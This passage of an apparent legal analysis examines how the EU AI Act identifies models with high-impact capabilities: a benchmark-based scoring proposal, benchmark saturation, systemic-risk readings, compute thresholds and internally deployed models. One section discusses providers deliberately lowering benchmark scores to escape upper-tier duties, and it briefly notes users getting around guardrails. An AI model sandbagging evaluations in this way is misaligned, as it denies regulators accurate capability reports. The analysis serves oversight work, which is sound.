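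Enforcement provides the closest thing to an official indication of which models count. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two sets. One set went to more than 30 companies, but it concerned copyright and summaries of training data, so that figure doesn't show how many companies have models in the upper tier. The other set concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A Swiss news report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Few people would dispute that these two companies belong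 at the frontier. Models several places behind theirs are harder to classify, and the Commission has not yet ruled publicly on one.

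## The experts' proposal: one reference model chosen by the regulator

The Guidelines leave open how to compare a model with the most advanced ones, and three outside experts have proposed a method. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's results on several tests into one score and compares it with the score of a single *reference model*, which the regulator chooses. Under this proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as the reference model.

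The experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. From September 2024 to June 2025, the centre and the AI Office managed a pool of 15 experts, who produced six studies on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission (2025), this work informed the Guidelines. But the editors of the studies warn against reading any of them as the Commission's position, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted this proposal. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

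### From several test scores to one

The method relies on principal component analysis, a statistical technique that summarises many related measurements with a few numbers. Suppose a hundred models take a maths test and a science test, and each model is a dot on a chart with its maths score on one axis and its science score on the other. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a single number that summarises both scores. The second component runs at right angles to the first and, in this example, shows whether a model is better at maths or at science than its overall level suggests.

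The single number leaves out less when the tests' scores are more strongly correlated. If two tests on the same scale have a correlation of 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ between models. If the tests are uncorrelated, it accounts for only 50%, no more than one of the tests would alone.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this technique to 77 language models from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the first component as "general capability" because it is a weighted average of all the tests. Within a family of similarly trained models, each doubling of training computation raises this component by about the same amount.

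Hobbhahn and colleagues adapt this for the Act in four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that benchmarks with different scales are comparable.
3. Find the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
4. Multiply a model's standardised scores by the weights and add up the results.

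The experts tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks, using February 2025 as the example date. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a collection of competition maths problems. It has 1,324 questions, according to *MATH Level 5*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. HumanEval tests simple programming. For actual use, the experts would add parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test whether a model can complete longer software tasks with tools.

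The four benchmarks gave the formula below. The letters stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro (P), GPQA-diamond (G), MATH-level-5 (M) and HumanEval (H), and a result of 73.5% counts as 0.735:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The table applies it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral.

| | GPT-4o result | Contribution | Mistral Large result | Contribution |
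|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (× 2.60) | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond (× 3.27) | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 (× 2.30) | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval (× 1.98) | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| Score | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

The experts give 0.993 and 0.942 because they calculated with unrounded weights. The gap between the two models is 0.05 either way. Mistral Large is better at maths, but GPT-4o makes up for this on the other three tests.

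A score of zero is the average for the models in the table. Once the columns are standardised, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights of between 23% and 26%, so the method doesn't treat science, the subject of GPQA-diamond, as the most important. GPQA-diamond has a large multiplier because models' scores differ less on it than on HumanEval (the weights imply a typical spread of about 15 points against 24).

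To save money, the experts would screen out weak models early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not be tested further. The others would need at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 to go on to the remaining tests. The experts call these percentages illustrative. In their table, 11 of the 33 models would pass this screening.

Providers have an unusual incentive to score low, because a low score exempts them from the upper-tier duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions and use the regulator's result if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the provider's own methods. They also expect providers to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That deterrent is weak close to the line. If GPT-4o is the reference model, a model that scores 1.04 could drop below the line by losing two points on GPQA-diamond, which few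 customers would notice.

### How far to trust the ranking

In the experts' example, the first component accounts for 69% of the variance, and the next two for 18% and 6%. The single number leaves out almost a third of the differences between models, more than in the study by Ruan and colleagues. Poor data may be part of the reason. The experts describe the example as a proof of concept with many known failures, such as a broken run of DeepSeek-R1, and they estimated a few missing results. The MATH-level-5 score for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is almost certainly wrong, because it is listed as 73%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

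To test the ranking, the experts altered the data and measured how much the order changed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. Tau is 1 if all pairs are in the same order, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Since 33 models form 528 pairs, each value of tau can be converted into the number of pairs that switch order.

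| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points on each result | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points on each result | 0.91 | 23 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

Removing models had even less effect. When the experts removed 20 of the 33 at random, tau still averaged 0.98. They conclude that the approach is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

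These tests measure the stability of the whole ranking, but a provider only cares whether its model is above or below the line. Most of the 528 pairs are models too far apart for realistic noise to reverse their order. But GPT-4o and Mistral Large are close together, and with fixed weights the smallest noise in the table would reverse their order about 39% of the time. Real tests can be that noisy. Epoch AI puts the standard error of an earlier Mistral Large's GPQA-diamond score at 2.7 points, and a 1.6-point change on that test would close the gap between the two models.

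Other researchers doubt that a single number can represent general capability. The *ADELE technical blog* calls it inconsistent to say language models have only one to three underlying capabilities while also calling their abilities "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. It adds that studies disagree about the number of capabilities largely because each uses different models and a limited set of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues list a similar limitation.

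In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the first component mostly reflects a model's size. A method that separates size from ability was better at predicting results on new tests. If the same were true here, the experts' score would partly reflect training computation, the measure it is meant to improve on. But size can't explain most of the experts' ranking. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model, comes first, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, is thirteenth.

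The bigger concern for the Act is a model that is exceptional in one dangerous field and ordinary elsewhere. A model that finds software flaws better than any other could fall below the threshold because its science results are mediocre. The Commission would then have to designate it individually.

### Where the line falls

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference model and call the choice arbitrary. They consider OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice for July 2025. The next table shows part of their ranking, with Epoch AI's estimates of training computation.

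| Place | Model | Score | Training computation in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o3-mini | 3.11 | Probably below 10^25 |
| 2 | o1-preview | 2.79 | Probably above 10^25 (estimate for o1) |
| 3 | o1-mini | 2.53 | Probably below 10^25 |
| 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Not on the list of models above 10^25 |
| 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | Not on the list of models above 10^25 |
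| 8 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 9 | GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 | Mistral Large | 0.94 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate for Mistral Large 2) |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 14 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

If GPT-4o is the reference model, nine of the 33 models reach the threshold. If it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six do, and if it is o1-preview, only two. The tests, results and weights are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the regulator's choice of reference model.

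The statistics matter much less, since a plain average of the four results puts the same nine, six and two models at or above the three lines. The experts expected something like this because the weights are nearly equal. For a regulator that wants a method more people can follow, they offer a simplified version with equal weights or weights the regulator sets itself.

The line also depends on how accurately the reference model is measured. The experts give o1-preview 72% on GPQA-diamond, while Epoch AI lists it at 50%. With the lower result and the same weights, o1-preview would score about 2.1, and three or four models would reach the line instead of two. An error in the reference model's result can change the status of several models, unlike an error in a candidate's result, which affects only that candidate.

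This ranking differs sharply from a ranking by training computation. Qwen2.5-72B is above the GPT-4o line, although its developer trained it with less than the threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 is also above the line, but it is not among the 33 models that Epoch AI believes exceeded the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is well below the line, although its training took almost four times the threshold. Only four of the nine models that reach the line are on Epoch AI's list, if the entry for o1 covers o1-preview.

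Epoch AI inferred the computation figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark results, so they are not independent evidence of how computation relates to benchmark results. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known computation, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It would have put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25, on the wrong side of the threshold. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B were not inferred this way, and those two models are enough to show that the two rankings conflict.

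A regulator that used the experts' method with GPT-4o as the reference model would therefore have to correct the compute presumption in both directions. The provider of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would have a good argument for leaving the upper tier, while the provider of a model like Qwen2.5-72B would have upper-tier duties even though the model had not reached the threshold that triggers notification under the Guidelines.

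### Moving the line every six months

Because the most advanced models change, the experts recommend an update every six months. The authority would replace saturated benchmarks, revise the instructions for running the tests and move the line. The new line should fall between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest one that does not.

This differs slightly from the example, where the line is the reference model's own score. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.78, is the weakest of the most advanced models, the next model down is Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 1.34. Any line between those scores separates the two models, but a new model that scores 1.6 would be in the upper tier if the line were 1.5 and outside it if the line were 1.78. Since Article 3(64) requires a candidate to match the most advanced models, the reference model's own score is easier to defend than a lower one.

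The update rule would fill one of the gaps in the Guidelines. When the line rises, models that fall below it lose their high-impact status, so their providers know when they can expect that to happen. A line that stays fixed for six months is also easier to plan around than one that moves with every release. In theory the authority could lower the line, but the experts consider that counter-intuitive because models keep improving.

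The rule only works if someone has already decided which models are the most advanced, because the authority has to find the weakest model in that group.

### Does the method find the answer or assume it?

Applying Article 3(64) requires ranking models and choosing a cutoff. Hobbhahn and colleagues provide the ranking, and the regulator sets the cutoff by naming the reference model. The regulator's choice therefore determines how many models count as the most advanced, and the method takes that choice as given.

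The experts write that the enforcement authority should choose the reference model on the basis of "legal, policy and risk considerations", and that their method works with any choice. Leaving the choice to the authority is reasonable, because no statistical technique can determine how many models the legislators had in mind. Publishing the benchmarks, formula and reference model would also help providers, because a company unsure of its model's status could run the tests and find out.

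The regulator's choice would still have to comply with the law. If it chose GPT-4o, which is ninth in the experts' ranking, a provider whose model only just matched GPT-4o's score could argue that a model with eight others ahead of it is not one of the "most advanced". Choosing o1-preview would avoid that objection but leave only two of the 33 models in the group. The regulator would need reasons that a court could review, and the experts give none because they consider this outside their task.

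Risk is the most doubtful of the three considerations. Article 3(64) compares capabilities and does not mention danger. If the authority picked a weaker reference model because models of that strength can already cause serious harm, it would in effect be using that model to set a minimum level of danger. Recital 111 gives this some support, since under it thresholds and benchmarks should predict systemic risk as well as capability. But that minimum should not rise merely because competitors release better models, as it would under the experts' six-monthly update.

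### What has become of the benchmarks

By late 2026, at least five of the six proposed benchmarks had become much less useful for comparing the leading models. The main reason is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. In 2025, they already thought it plausible that HumanEval was saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly saturated.

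HumanEval has since become a standard example of the problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a test that saturated rapidly, and reports high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied. *MathArena* (2025) describes the whole MATH collection as largely saturated. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running a 500-question version of MATH on new models. The top three results on its *MATH 500* page, from January 2026, are 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, though that version also includes easier problems than MATH-level-5.

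GPQA-diamond remained useful for longer, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. As of 1 September 2026, the top three results on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. MMLU-Pro scores have levelled off lower. The top three on the *MMLU-Pro* page of Artificial Analysis, another testing company, are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%. The company has removed the test from its overall index, as VentureBeat reported.

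With a ceiling of 100%, the experts' own rule would keep both GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro. The third-best model would need 99% for a test to count as saturated, and it has 94.70% on GPQA-diamond and 89.5% on MMLU-Pro. The experts let the regulator lower the ceiling when errors in a test make a perfect score impossible. GPQA-diamond would count as saturated if the regulator set its ceiling at 95.6%, but not at 97%.

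Akhtar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the top models can be told apart. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap and call the result R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. For the top five models on Vals AI's GPQA-diamond page, the index is about 0.97, and 0.9 or above counts as very high. This calculation cautiously treats the 198-question test as if it had only about 14 questions. If all 198 counted in full, the index would be 0.64, which they would call moderate.

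SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 real software faults for a model to repair. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and advised other developers to do the same. It gives its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a representative sample of 50, which the experts suggest to save money, would contain about eight flawed tasks. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original solutions or task descriptions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

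The experts' formula can still separate weak models from strong ones, but because its benchmarks are saturated, it can no longer reliably distinguish models that match the leaders from those that nearly do, which is the distinction the Act needs. A model that answered every question correctly would score 4.90, and one with 90% on MMLU-Pro, 95% on GPQA-diamond, 96% on MATH-level-5 and 98% on HumanEval already scores about 4.3. The gap between first and third place on GPQA-diamond changes the score by only 0.025, half the difference between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

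The experts expected benchmarks to become less useful over time, so they recommend replacing them regularly. But replacements are hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but lasted only months, so even an update every six months may come too late. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The experts also suggest keeping questions secret to guard against memorisation, but this may not make a test last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only eight of their 60 were private.

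Harder tests also tend to conflict with the experts' other conditions. The experts want benchmarks that providers can run themselves, ideally for less than $1,000 and with no more than three days' work by one person. Epoch AI sees the most promise in tests that include images, take much longer, need human graders or go beyond what human experts can do, and it expects these to take more time and money to create. A regulator that wanted to distinguish between the leading models in 2026 would probably have to accept tests that are more expensive and complicated than the experts wanted.

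## The critics' reading: the comparison should give way to explicit thresholds

The Commission and the experts both accept that the law should compare models with the most advanced ones. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to this comparison in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They think the legislators made a "conceptual error" when they defined systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, because a model far from the frontier can do large-scale harm.

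Hacker and colleagues start from finance, where a systemic risk is the danger that an entire system breaks down, as when one bank's failure brings down others. The connections between institutions matter more there than the properties of any single one. They apply the same idea to AI. If hundreds of companies screen job applicants with products built on one model, a bias in that model affects hiring at all of them, regardless of how advanced the model is. They also cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures, and old AI software in banks that keeps failing. The banking example is weaker, because software that does only one job is not a general-purpose model and would be outside these rules.

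### The moving target and the plateau

The critics' main objection is what they call the "moving target problem". When newer models push an older one out of the most advanced group, the older model loses its systemic-risk classification even though its risks and uses haven't changed. Products built on it stay on sale, but its provider no longer has to assess systemic risks or report serious incidents.

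In practice, the problem may affect new models more than old ones. A model that entered the upper tier through the compute presumption has no clear way out, but a new model benefits from a higher line immediately. Suppose one provider notifies the Commission of a model that scores 88 when the line is 85. Two years later, another provider notifies it of a model with the same score, but the line is now 95. The second provider has a good argument for staying out of the upper tier, while the first may still be in it, so two equally capable models could have different duties because of when their providers notified the Commission.

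Hacker and colleagues add that during a capability plateau, when the best models stop improving, it becomes "entirely fuzzy" which models count as the most advanced. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that other developers catch up and scores bunch together. If the leader scores 90 and the next models score 89.6, 89.2 and 88.8, a test with an error of one point cannot separate any model from its neighbours, and no gap shows where the group ends. A model that equals the leader still clearly "matches" it under the definition, so the doubt is about the models with lower scores.

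Saturated benchmarks cause the same difficulty even while models are improving, so the problem is more immediate than the word "plateau" suggests.

### Three meanings of "specific"

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of this phrase. The table applies each to a hypothetical case in which a biological attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts with help from an older model and five times in 1,000 with help from a leading one.

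| What must be specific | Test | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The category of risk | Do only the most advanced models create this kind of risk? | Not systemic, because the older model also helps attackers |
| The level of risk | Is the risk significantly higher with the most advanced models? | Systemic, because the risk is five times as high |
| The underlying capability, which other models may share | Do the most advanced models have the capability that causes the risk? | Systemic, as are harms from ordinary text generation |

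If the category of risk had to be specific to the most advanced models, the definition would exclude cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, because older models can already give some help with them. That would leave very little. A definition that also accepted capabilities shared with older models would cover a great deal, including discrimination and false statements in ordinary generated text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition like this, but they conclude that the current law refers to the level of risk.

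The critics have a good case for this reading. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so risk is a matter of degree. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Article 51 uses benchmarks and training computation to identify high-impact capabilities, which would make little sense if the ability to write text were enough.

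The critics also rely on the code of practice, which lists narrower capabilities such as cyber offence, and on paragraphs 34 and 35 of the Guidelines. Those two paragraphs mainly concern how a provider can contest its classification. Paragraph 5 supports the critics' reading more directly, because it describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

Under this reading, the baseline for comparison also moves as less advanced models improve. Suppose that new, cheaper models are still far behind the leaders overall but raise the attack's success rate to 4.8 in 1,000. The leading model's rate of 5 in 1,000 would no longer be significantly higher, so the risk would stop being systemic just as dangerous help became easier to get. Hacker and colleagues accept that this follows from the current text, which is one reason they want to change it. Someone must also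 choose which less advanced models to use for the comparison. A leading model may add almost no risk compared with a model just below the "most advanced" cutoff, but a great deal compared with one from 2022.

### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Hacker and colleagues also argue that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for classification, and that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, the law would classify any model among the most advanced as systemically risky, even one with near-perfect guardrails. Guardrails stop a model from giving dangerous help, for example by making it refuse certain requests.

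The wording of Article 51(1) counts against the critics' reading. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, a model belongs in the upper tier if it meets "any of the following conditions", and the first is that it has high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the article seems "at first glance" to make capabilities sufficient, but they rely instead on its purpose and the surrounding rules.

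In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission rejects the kind of argument their example depends on. A provider cannot keep a model out of the upper tier by pointing to existing or planned mitigations, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count its guardrails towards that duty.

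This is sensible. If good guardrails removed a model from the upper tier, its provider would no longer have the upper-tier duty to test and maintain them. Users can also find ways around guardrails, and the upper tier requires adversarial testing to find these weaknesses.

Article 52(2) gives the critics better support. It lets a provider argue that, exceptionally, a model presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics" even though it meets the high-impact condition. That option would be pointless if models with high-impact capabilities always presented systemic risk. In paragraph 33 of the Guidelines, the Commission accepts that such cases may exist, and paragraph 40 rules out only arguments based on mitigations. The Guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed, though one might be that a model matches the leaders in languages and law but is poor at biology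 and programming.

Overall, the text favours the Commission. High-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the upper tier, and the absence of systemic risk is an exception the provider has to prove. If systemic risk were a separate condition of classification, as Hacker and colleagues propose, the Commission would presumably have to establish such a risk before the duties applied. The compute presumption would not establish one, because it covers only capabilities.

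The Commission's position on mitigations is less secure than its position on capabilities. The Guidelines are not binding, and Article 52(2) does not exclude guardrails from a model's "specific characteristics". A provider could argue that a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is such a characteristic. But a court would probably agree with the Commission. Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to mitigate systemic risks, so the legislators evidently expected models with mitigations to stay in that tier.

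### Separating the risk from the duties

Hacker and colleagues want the Act to treat two questions separately: which models can create systemic risk, and which providers should have the extra duties. They would answer the first without regard to a model's rank. For the second, they suggest explicit thresholds, which could include:

- a minimum amount of training computation;
- a minimum level of capability, measured by benchmarks;
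- a release date after a specified point in time;
- the size of the company that provides the model.

The critics propose no figures for the thresholds. They consider it legitimate to spare smaller companies, give providers a clear cutoff or concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of risk, but they object to a definition that implies models outside the upper tier cannot create systemic risk.

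A provider could use any of these thresholds to determine its status without knowing which models lead the world. But a release date alone would include every new model, however weak, and a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. Those two would be more useful as conditions added to a threshold for computation or benchmark scores.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. A platform with 50 million users remains subject to these duties even if a rival reaches 300 million. However, a fixed threshold would become outdated faster for AI. The Union's population changes slowly, so 45 million users will be a similar share of it in ten years, while the computation used to train leading models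 has grown quickly.

Explicit thresholds might not cover the critics' examples either. An image model used to make fake nude pictures could fall well below a high compute threshold. Its risks could then count as systemic under the law, but its provider would still have no upper-tier duties. The Commission may already be able to designate such a model if it has enough users, although Hacker and colleagues object that the criteria in Annex XIII remain tied to the most advanced models.

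Only Parliament and the Council can remove the comparison from Article 3(64), and thresholds based on release date or company size would probably need new legislation too.

### The dispute over the compute threshold

The compute threshold of 10^25 operations is already explicit, and governments and experts have been urging the Commission to update it since at least 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest the presumption under Article 52(2), so the experts probably meant a clearer or easier procedure.

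Raising the threshold would release every model below the new threshold from the presumption, including any highly capable ones. A rebuttal mechanism would release only models whose providers made a convincing case, but someone would still have to decide what such a case must show. If the test remained whether a model is among the most advanced, the Commission would still need to identify those models.

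The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about an update, and preferred to keep it separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a legal news item from February, describes an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. A review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, but the Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. If those criteria include the benchmarks that Article 51(3) allows the Commission to add, it was due to work on the compute threshold before it worked on measuring capability directly.

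Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, and as of late November it does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act to change the threshold. Uuk's summary of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states, mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). That omission is only weak evidence that nothing is in preparation.

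### Does a fixed threshold age?

The delay illustrates the standard reply to the critics, which is that a fixed threshold goes out of date, while a comparison with the leading models adjusts as they improve. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, warn that training computation may quickly become a poor guide to risk. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to get strong performance with less computation. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, but state that the views are their own.

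A compute threshold can become too low and too high at the same time. Unremarkable models cross it once ordinary developers can afford 10^25 operations, while strong models can fall below it as better methods reduce the computation they need. If the computation needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model that needed 4 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would need only 5 × 10^24 in 2026, half the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as France and Germany's position might imply, would exempt more unremarkable models from the presumption, but also more strong ones.

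These problems with measuring computation do not apply in the same way to a fixed level of capability. If the threshold were the ability to guide an untrained person through an attack on a power grid, more models would pass it each year, but only because more of them could provide that help. Hacker and colleagues could reasonably call that a success. But if society adapts to a given capability, as the Commission thinks it may, the threshold would eventually cover models that no longer pose much danger.

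A relative threshold also needs maintenance. The tests used to rank models go out of date, even though the words "most advanced" do not, and someone has to repeat the ranking as new models appear. If the Commission neglects the ranking, providers have no reliable line to compare their models with, whereas under a neglected fixed threshold they at least know which number applies to them, even if it is a bad one.

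## Whether unreleased models count

AI companies often use their strongest models in-house before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. It also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026. If unreleased models count among the "most advanced", a provider may have to compare its model with rivals that it cannot buy or test.

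An unreleased model could serve as a standard for judging other models even if the Act imposes no duties on its developer, because the comparison itself creates no duties for that developer. Similarly, a rule about "the fastest cars" could use a racing car as its standard even if traffic law did not apply on the race track. Most legal writing deals only with the developer's duties.

Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced "general-purpose AI models", a term that Article 3(63) defines. A model outside that definition cannot count as one of the most advanced, however capable it is.

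### The exclusion for research and development

The best argument against counting unreleased models is the exception at the end of Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means first supplying it on the Union market. A model that its developer is still testing has not reached any market, and testing is part of development.

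But the exception covers a model only if it is not on the market and is used for research, development or prototyping. If a company keeps a model in-house and uses it only to answer customers' emails, the model meets the first condition but not the second, so the exception doesn't cover it.

Article 3(63) does not specify whether a model must be used only for research to be excluded, or whether some research use is enough. Recital 97 describes the excluded models more narrowly, as those used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Pistillo notes that the Court of Justice lets a recital clarify a rule but not depart from it. Since the article could be read either way, a court could reasonably rely on the recital to limit the exclusion to models used only for research.

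It is also unclear whether the exception covers research *on* the model or research done *with* it. Companies increasingly use their models to help design the next ones. If that counts as "development", a company could use a model far more advanced than anything on sale for its whole research programme, and the model would never legally become a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) supports the narrower reading. It excludes research, testing and development "regarding" AI models from the Act until the models go on the market or into service, and Pistillo reads this as work on the model itself. The exception in Article 3(63)'s definition would then cover the same work.

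| What staff do with an unreleased model | Does Article 3(63) exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Test it before launch | Yes |
| Use it only to design the next model | Only if "development" includes work on other models |
| Test it and also answer customers' emails with it | Only if some research use is enough |
| Use it only to answer customers' emails | No |

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) criticises the exception as vague. It asks when a general-purpose model is "used for research" and how prototyping could ever be the sole purpose of a model with systemic risk.

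The exception for models "before they are placed on the market" makes more sense if it covers any model that has not been placed on the market, including one that never will be. A critic could argue that it covers only models intended for release, since the wording seems to assume that they will reach the market. But an abandoned prototype would then count as a general-purpose AI model, while a nearly finished product would not.

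### When in-house use counts as placing on the market

Recital 97 also contains the best argument for the other side. It works in four steps:

1. A company builds its own model into its own AI system, such as a coding assistant.
2. The company puts the system into service. Under Article 3(11), this includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union".
3. Under the recital, the model then counts as placed on the market.
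4. The exception in Article 3(63) applies only before that point, so it no longer covers the model.

If staff in a Dublin office use such an assistant in their daily work, the model inside it could therefore be a general-purpose AI model even though no customer has ever used it. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive of his two main arguments for covering internal models. Companies usually have to build a model into a system before it is much use, because the model alone has no access to their code, data or computing power.

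Under the recital, however, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its questions and answers, the European Commission says this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

That condition looks circular, since whether a model has systemic risk depends on the reference set, and whether the model is in the reference set may depend on this relief. The circularity does not affect a model stronger than every released one, because that model has high-impact capabilities whether or not it is in the set itself. The status is uncertain only for an unreleased model near the threshold.

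The Commission and the recital also describe the relief differently. Under the Commission's description, a model that qualifies does not count as placed on the market, while the passage of the recital that Pistillo quotes removes only the duties. The developer is free of the duties either way, but under the recital's wording the model could still count as placed on the market, and so be available for comparison with other companies' models.

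Pistillo's other argument is that "placing on the market" directly covers a company's use of a model in its own business. The Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation uses the same phrase for goods that a trader uses in its own business. The Guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo acknowledges that this reading may not fit the natural meaning of the words. This reading would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

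The main objection to both arguments comes from Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market *or put them into service*, but in the same sentence it mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act would cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the strongest general ones. He still concludes that the question is open.

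Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. She starts from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in its own technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in that incident. The fact that an unreleased model can harm outsiders is a strong reason to regulate its developer, but a much weaker reason to measure other models against it.

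### Models still in training

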